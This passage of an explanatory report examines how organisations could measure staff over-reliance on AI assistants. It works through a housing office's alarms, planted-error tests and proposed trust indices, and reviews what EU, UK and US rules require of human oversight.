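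Parts of this dashboard already exist. Operators routinely log accuracy and latency, Anthropic logs whether users of its coding agent approve or interrupt its work, and airports plant false threats every day. Combining these parts is a proposal, as are Lee's measures. Neither Lee nor the airport studies show that the combination would reduce over-reliance on an AI assistant.

### What an alarm should trigger

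A figure can move by chance. If a dashboard has ten independent figures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm per quarter, the chance of at least one false alarm in a quarter is about 40%. The office could wait for a second bad result before redesigning the software, but it shouldn't wait to act on an error that could cause someone to lose their home.

| Alarm | What to check first | What to do if the change is real |
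|---|---|---|
| Accuracy falls | Whether the law or the mix of questions has changed | Go back to the previous model, or switch the assistant off for that task |
| Response time rises | Whether the delay affects every task | Fix the delay, and check whether clerks are skipping sources to catch up |
| More wrong answers accepted | Whether the planted errors became harder to spot | Make evidence easier to check, and require a second reader for high-stakes letters |
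| More right answers rejected | Whether a new warning or a recent failure has alarmed people | Remove vague warnings, and show clerks where the assistant is reliable |
| Checking rate falls | Whether errors have also become rarer, and whether links to sources still work | Repair the links or give clerks more time, unless fewer checks are now worthwhile |

Lee also pairs each measure with a response. When people accept too many wrong answers, Lee's suggestions include practice on known failures, marking out tasks where nobody should use the AI, and asking people to justify high-risk decisions. When people take too long to override the AI, Lee recommends making overrides easier. These are reasonable starting points, but they need testing because, as Microsoft warns, remedies for over-reliance can backfire.

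Because accuracy can improve while over-reliance gets worse, the office should also count the wrong answers that clerks accept. Suppose a new model halves the number of wrong answers about notice periods from 500 to 250 a quarter, while the share of them that clerks accept rises from 30% to 50%. The number of wrong answers accepted falls from 150 to 125. Tenants are slightly better off, so the office shouldn't go back to the old model just because the acceptance rate has risen. But if it could bring the rate back to 30% with the new model, clerks would accept only 75 wrong answers.

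### Faster answers and added friction

A faster response doesn't save the clerk time if she needs that much longer to check it. The office should therefore also record how long she takes to finish a correct letter. By this measure, an assistant that replies in two seconds with no sources may be slower than one that takes eight seconds and shows the relevant passage.

Users often treat a fast reply as a sign of accuracy, so speed may also affect how much they trust an answer. But a quick reply also leaves a busy clerk more time to open the statute. Shaw and Nave's time limit on puzzles made little difference to how often people followed wrong advice, but it limited people's thinking time, not the AI's response time. An operator could test the effect of response time by delaying a random selection of replies by a few seconds and comparing the resulting letters with those written after undelayed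 replies.

Adding friction means making people do something before they can use an answer, such as waiting, confirming they have read the source, or writing down their own view. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* notes that designs that force people to think can also cause under-reliance and increase mental effort. A drop in accepted wrong answers is therefore not enough to show that friction works.

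Suppose the housing service adds a 20-second pause to answers about notice periods, and the results are as follows.

| Per quarter | Without the pause | With the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 500 | 150 (30%) | 100 (20%) |
| Right answers rejected, out of 9,500 | 475 (5%) | 760 (8%) |
| Time spent waiting | 0 hours | 56 hours |

The pause prevents clerks from accepting 50 wrong answers, but makes them reject 285 more right ones. If one in ten of those rejections leads a clerk to send her own wrong answer instead, that adds about 29 errors, and tenants still receive about 21 fewer wrong letters. If one in five does, the pause adds 57 errors, more than the 50 it prevents. Extending it to questions about opening hours, where errors hardly matter, would waste another 167 hours a quarter. To find out whether the pause is worth keeping, the service would have to introduce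 it for a random half of its clerks and audit the letters clerks send, including those where they rejected the assistant's answer.

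## Can one index sum up over-trust, and do laws require one?

The housing service's dashboard has twelve figures. A director responsible for ten such services would have 120 figures to compare every quarter, so she might reasonably ask for one score per service. She could then rank the services and step in when a score crossed a limit. A regulator might want a single score for the same reasons.

Practitioners do want figures they can compare. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) describes three workshops that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held in 2025. One participant complained that people calculated metrics differently for different uses of AI, which made it hard to build shared monitoring tools. But shared definitions would solve that problem without merging the results into one number.

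### Two proposed indices

Rachel Hor, a doctoral candidate who has worked in industry, argues for a single score in *The AI Measurement Gap Nobody Talks About*, published by Insurance Thought Leadership. She says chief risk officers almost never know whether claims handlers trust an AI system too much or too little. She proposes the Triadic Trust Scale, which produces a score called the Trust Fidelity Index. The scale covers whether institutions and regulators support an appropriate level of trust, whether staff rely on the system to the right degree, and whether people can scrutinize its outputs.

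The article says the scale can distinguish over-reliance from under-reliance, but it reports no validation data, such as evidence that people with poor scores accept more wrong answers. Until someone publishes such data, the claim is unproven. The scale's three parts could also offset each other. If the system became easier to scrutinize while staff became more careless, the total might not change.

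*Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* takes a different approach, using performance instead of a questionnaire. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) proposes two linked measures, which in effect are:

dependency ratio = AI's performance ÷ performance of the person and AI together

human reliance index = 1 − dependency ratio

A dependency ratio below 0.5 counts as "human-dominant". A ratio from 0.8 to 1 counts as "AI-dominated" and indicates a risk that people are letting the AI think for them. Above 1, the person and the AI together do worse than the AI is expected to do. The paper describes these bands as heuristic and tests the measures only in a simulation.

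Here is what happens if we apply the ratio to the clerk's 200 notices, where the AI is right 80% of the time.

| Person | Final accuracy | Dependency ratio | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk | 75.5% | 1.06 | Worse than the AI |
| Copies every AI answer | 80% | 1.00 | AI-dominated |
| Never reads the AI's answers, and is right 80% of the time | 80% | 1.00 | AI-dominated |
| Always chooses the better of her own answer and the AI's | 95% | 0.84 | AI-dominated |
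| Gets everything right | 100% | 0.80 | AI-dominated |

With this AI, nobody can score below 0.80, so even a perfect clerk appears to be at risk of delegating too much, as does a colleague who never looks at the AI's answers. The ratio compares two levels of performance and does not measure whether people followed the AI or checked it.

Some questionnaires have better evidence, but each measures something narrower. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of such measures, describes a scale by Hou and colleagues that classifies people's use of AI as reflective, cautious, thoughtless or collaborative. Hou and colleagues found these four patterns in 800 responses, then tested them on 730 others and on 1,173 from a second task. The review also describes a three-question trust scale by McGrath and colleagues. Scores on this scale changed when the researchers made a system more or less trustworthy.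 The scores also predicted whether people intended to rely on the system, which is different from accepting its mistakes.

The review recommends keeping reliance, trust and dependency separate. Combining them in one index could make opposite problems cancel out. For example, the students in Skitka's flight experiment underestimated their aid's accuracy but still relied on it too much, so an average of their trust and reliance might have looked about right.

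### When over-reliance rises and harm falls

Even a simple, well-defined index can mislead. Suppose an office switches to a model that makes far fewer mistakes, and its clerks become much less likely to notice those that remain.

| Per 1,000 answers | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 100 (10%) | 20 (2%) |
| Share of wrong answers that clerks accept | 40% | 90% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 40 (4%) | 18 (1.8%) |
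| Loss at €500 per accepted error | €20,000 | €9,000 |

The over-reliance rate has more than doubled, while the loss has fallen by more than half. An office that judged models by the over-reliance rate would go back to model A and make its tenants worse off.

This pattern is plausible. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an "accuracy-trust paradox", in which people trust accurate systems more, and those who trust a system more are less likely to detect its failures. Model B's remaining mistakes may also be harder to spot.

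Model B would do more harm than model A only if its errors were, on average, more than 2.2 times as harmful (40 ÷ 18). That could happen if it stopped making mistakes about opening hours but still made them about eviction dates. The office therefore needs to know which errors clerks accept as well as how many.

Someone might try to solve the problem by averaging the model's accuracy with the share of its errors that clerks reject. If the two count equally, model A scores 0.75 and model B scores 0.54:

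model A: (0.90 + 0.60) ÷ 2 = 0.75

model B: (0.98 + 0.10) ÷ 2 = 0.54

Model B scores higher only if accuracy gets more than about 86% of the total weight. The choice of weights therefore determines which model scores higher, and the data can't show which weights are right. An office that knew how much loss each kind of error causes could calculate the expected loss directly, as in the table, and wouldn't need the index.

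The 90% still matters because model B could become less reliable. If a change in the law made it wrong on 10% of questions and clerks went on accepting 90% of its errors, they would adopt 90 wrong answers in every 1,000, more than twice as many as with model A. The office should report current harm and the acceptance rate separately, since one can improve while the other gets worse.

### When two problems average out

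Combining groups of people can completely hide a problem. Suppose trainees and senior clerks each disagree with the AI 100 times, and an ideal decision-maker would know how often each group should follow it.

| Group | Disagreements | Should follow the AI | Did follow the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainees | 100 | 70 | 90 |
| Senior clerks | 100 | 50 | 30 |
| Everyone | 200 | 120 | 120 |

The office as a whole follows the AI exactly as often as it should, although trainees follow it 20 more times than they should and senior clerks 20 fewer. If the director noticed the trainees' problem and told everyone to trust the AI less, the senior clerks would probably do worse.

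The index could instead average the sizes of the gaps, ignoring their direction. The result would be 20 points, so the director would know that something was wrong, but not whether people were relying on the AI too much or too little. The director would still need the separate figures to decide what to do.

### When the score becomes a target

A measure often stops being useful once people have a reason to improve it. Economists call this Goodhart's law, and Rao and colleagues report that workshop participants named it a major challenge for monitoring AI. The participants also named the streetlight effect, the tendency to look where data are easy to find. For example, an office might count clicks on the statute because its software already logs them.

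The wrong target can also make over-reliance worse. Hor describes an algorithm that UnitedHealth, a US health insurer, used to project how long patients would need rehabilitation. Managers allegedly told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of its projections. If so, staff had a reason to follow the algorithm even when they thought it was wrong. Plaintiffs in ongoing lawsuits allege that the algorithm was wrong 90% of the time.

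A target for reducing over-reliance would push people toward under-reliance. A clerk whose bonus depended on accepting few wrong answers could get a perfect score by rejecting every answer, right or wrong, but her letters would then take as long as they did before the office had an AI assistant.

Managers can also improve the score by changing the test. Suppose clerks catch 90% of obvious planted errors and 40% of subtle ones. If half the planted errors are obvious, clerks accept 35% of all planted errors. If nine in ten are obvious, they accept only 15%, although they are no more careful.

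Pairing each target with a second measure makes these tricks easier to detect.

| Target | How to improve it without being more careful | What to measure beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Accept fewer wrong answers | Reject anything doubtful | Right answers rejected, and time taken to finish a correct letter |
| Check more answers | Open the statute without reading it | Whether people can say what it said, and whether they catch more errors |
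| Catch more planted errors | Plant obvious ones | Natural errors that a random audit finds people accepted |
| Override the AI more often | Change its wording | Whether the changes made the answer better |

Someone could still manipulate both measures in a pair, but it would be harder. For instance, rejecting more answers lowers the number of wrong answers accepted but also raises the number of right answers rejected.

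### Surveillance and blame

To calculate any of these measures, an employer has to keep records of what people read, accept and change. Rao and colleagues describe the resulting conflict between privacy and detail. Timestamps and descriptions of activity can help identify a person even if the record doesn't name them, but removing these details makes the record less useful.

Reporting results only for groups reduces the risk. The office loses little by doing so, because one clerk sees too few planted errors in a year for a reliable score. But group reporting doesn't guarantee privacy. Suppose the office reports that ten clerks accepted 30 of 100 planted errors. One clerk then leaves, and the office republishes the same results without her, as 22 of 90. Anyone can work out that she accepted eight of ten. The office should therefore set a minimum group size and avoid publishing results for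 groups that differ by only a few people.

Close monitoring may also encourage staff to use AI on their own phones. Workshop participants already worried about not knowing which systems people used on personal devices. If the most careless use moved to those phones, the office's score would improve without making tenants any safer.

An index of "user over-trust" can also lead people to blame users when the cause lies elsewhere. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that over-reliance can come from systems that don't give reliable estimates of their own uncertainty, interfaces with no friction, and organizations that treat AI as authoritative. All of these can lead people to think that checking is unnecessary or impossible. Lee accordingly defines the safety measures to attribute harm to the AI's influence and governance failures as well as to human error.

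An employer can test how much the screen's design matters. Suppose clerks accept 50% of wrong answers when the screen only links to the statute, and a similar group accepts 30% when it shows the relevant passage. The design then accounts for about 20 percentage points, so the employer should change the screen before retraining the clerks.

A company that measures over-trust itself may not want to publish the result. One workshop participant asked how anyone could trust companies to monitor their own compliance when so many compliance failures occur. An independent auditor could help by choosing the sample of answers, approving the planted errors and checking the raw counts. To do this, the auditor would need to see individual records, but could keep them from managers and publish only group results.

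### What the EU requires

A law can require companies to make oversight of AI possible without requiring them to measure whether it works. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text of that article of the EU's AI Act, requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be "enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to remain aware of automation bias, understand the system's limits, interpret the system's output, override it and stop the system. It doesn't require anyone to count how many wrong outputs these people accept.

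Awareness alone is a weak safeguard. The students in Skitka's experiment and in the second Bahner experiment knew that their aids could be wrong, but usually followed the wrong advice anyway. To find out whether its warnings and controls work, a provider would have to test people on outputs with known errors, though Article 14 doesn't require such a test.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act mentions, and that the legislative history doesn't explain why. They argue that the causes of the bias don't match the way the Act divides responsibility between a system's provider and the organization that uses it. For example, a provider may design a screen that makes checking easy, but an employer who demands forty letters by noon can leave staff too little time to check.

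Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces from a distance. Before anyone acts on a match, at least two competent people must verify it separately. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

The benefit of a second reviewer depends on how independently she checks. If each reviewer accepts 40% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will accept 16%, but if the second always agrees with the first, both will accept 40%. You can't tell from two signatures on a form whether the reviewers checked independently.

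These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system.

### What the UK and US ask for

In the UK, over-reliance can change the legal status of a decision. In March 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, published draft guidance titled *Automated decision-making, including profiling*. It defines an automated decision as one made without meaningful human involvement that has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. People affected by such decisions have extra protections, including ways to contest them and to have a human intervene.

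According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, the ICO wants human involvement to be active and not tokenistic, with reviewers trained to understand the system's logic, outputs and limits. If an official signs whatever the AI recommends, her signature may therefore not count as human involvement. This standard requires an organization to judge the quality of human review, but doesn't set a maximum rate of over-reliance.

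The ICO came closer to describing a measure in 2019. It advised that monitoring reports should flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). The ICO also said that organizations shouldn't penalize reviewers for overriding the system, and should give them relevant information that the system doesn't use.

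Evidence of genuine assessment is essential, because even a careful reviewer will agree with a system that is nearly always right. Sometimes a record of the time spent is enough to raise serious doubt about whether reviewers assessed the cases. Hor cites a 2023 investigation by the news organization ProPublica into the US insurer Cigna, where doctors signed off batches of rejected claims without opening patients' files. They denied 300,000 claims in two months and spent 1.2 seconds on each.

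The ICO's *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, gives more practical advice. It suggests that organizations log when and why reviewers override an AI system. It also suggests that they document how they test the system, including the sample size and target accuracy, and report the results to senior managers. These records would provide much of what an organization needs to measure over-reliance, but the tests concern the system's accuracy and bias, and an override log doesn't include errors that reviewers missed.

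The ICO has evidence that human oversight varies widely. Its *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a survey of organizations using AI in which 84% said they checked its outputs, 67% reported significant checking, and 2% reported no oversight. But A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations* reports that when the ICO examined more than 30 employers' use of automated recruitment tools, it found that employers often relied on them without effective human oversight. These findings cover different groups of organizations, so they don't directly conflict, but the second is a reason not to treat an employer's statement that staff check outputs as proof that they do.

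Regulators can be much more specific when they want something measured. The ICO expects employers that use automated recruitment to test for bias regularly and review it every month, according to Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment*. The tests cover unfair treatment of applicants, not how often recruiters accept the AI's mistakes. The consultation on the wider guidance ran until 29 May 2026. Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment* says the ICO expected to publish the final version later in the year, before a statutory code of practice.

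In the US, NIST released a general framework for managing AI risks in 2023 and a companion for generative AI in 2024, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*. The profile lists over-reliance and automation bias under a risk called "Human-AI Configuration". This risk also includes people avoiding AI that could help them, so a score for over-trust alone would leave out part of it. Because the profile is voluntary, it doesn't create a legal duty to measure over-trust or avoidance.

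NIST's later work suggests that a mandatory index would be premature. Rao and colleagues suggest that there has been relatively little research on monitoring how people interact with AI. Workshop participants said it was often unclear what to measure, and they lacked reliable right answers to compare outputs with. A regulator could already require companies to disclose their test methods and raw counts, but would struggle to choose one index for everyone to use.
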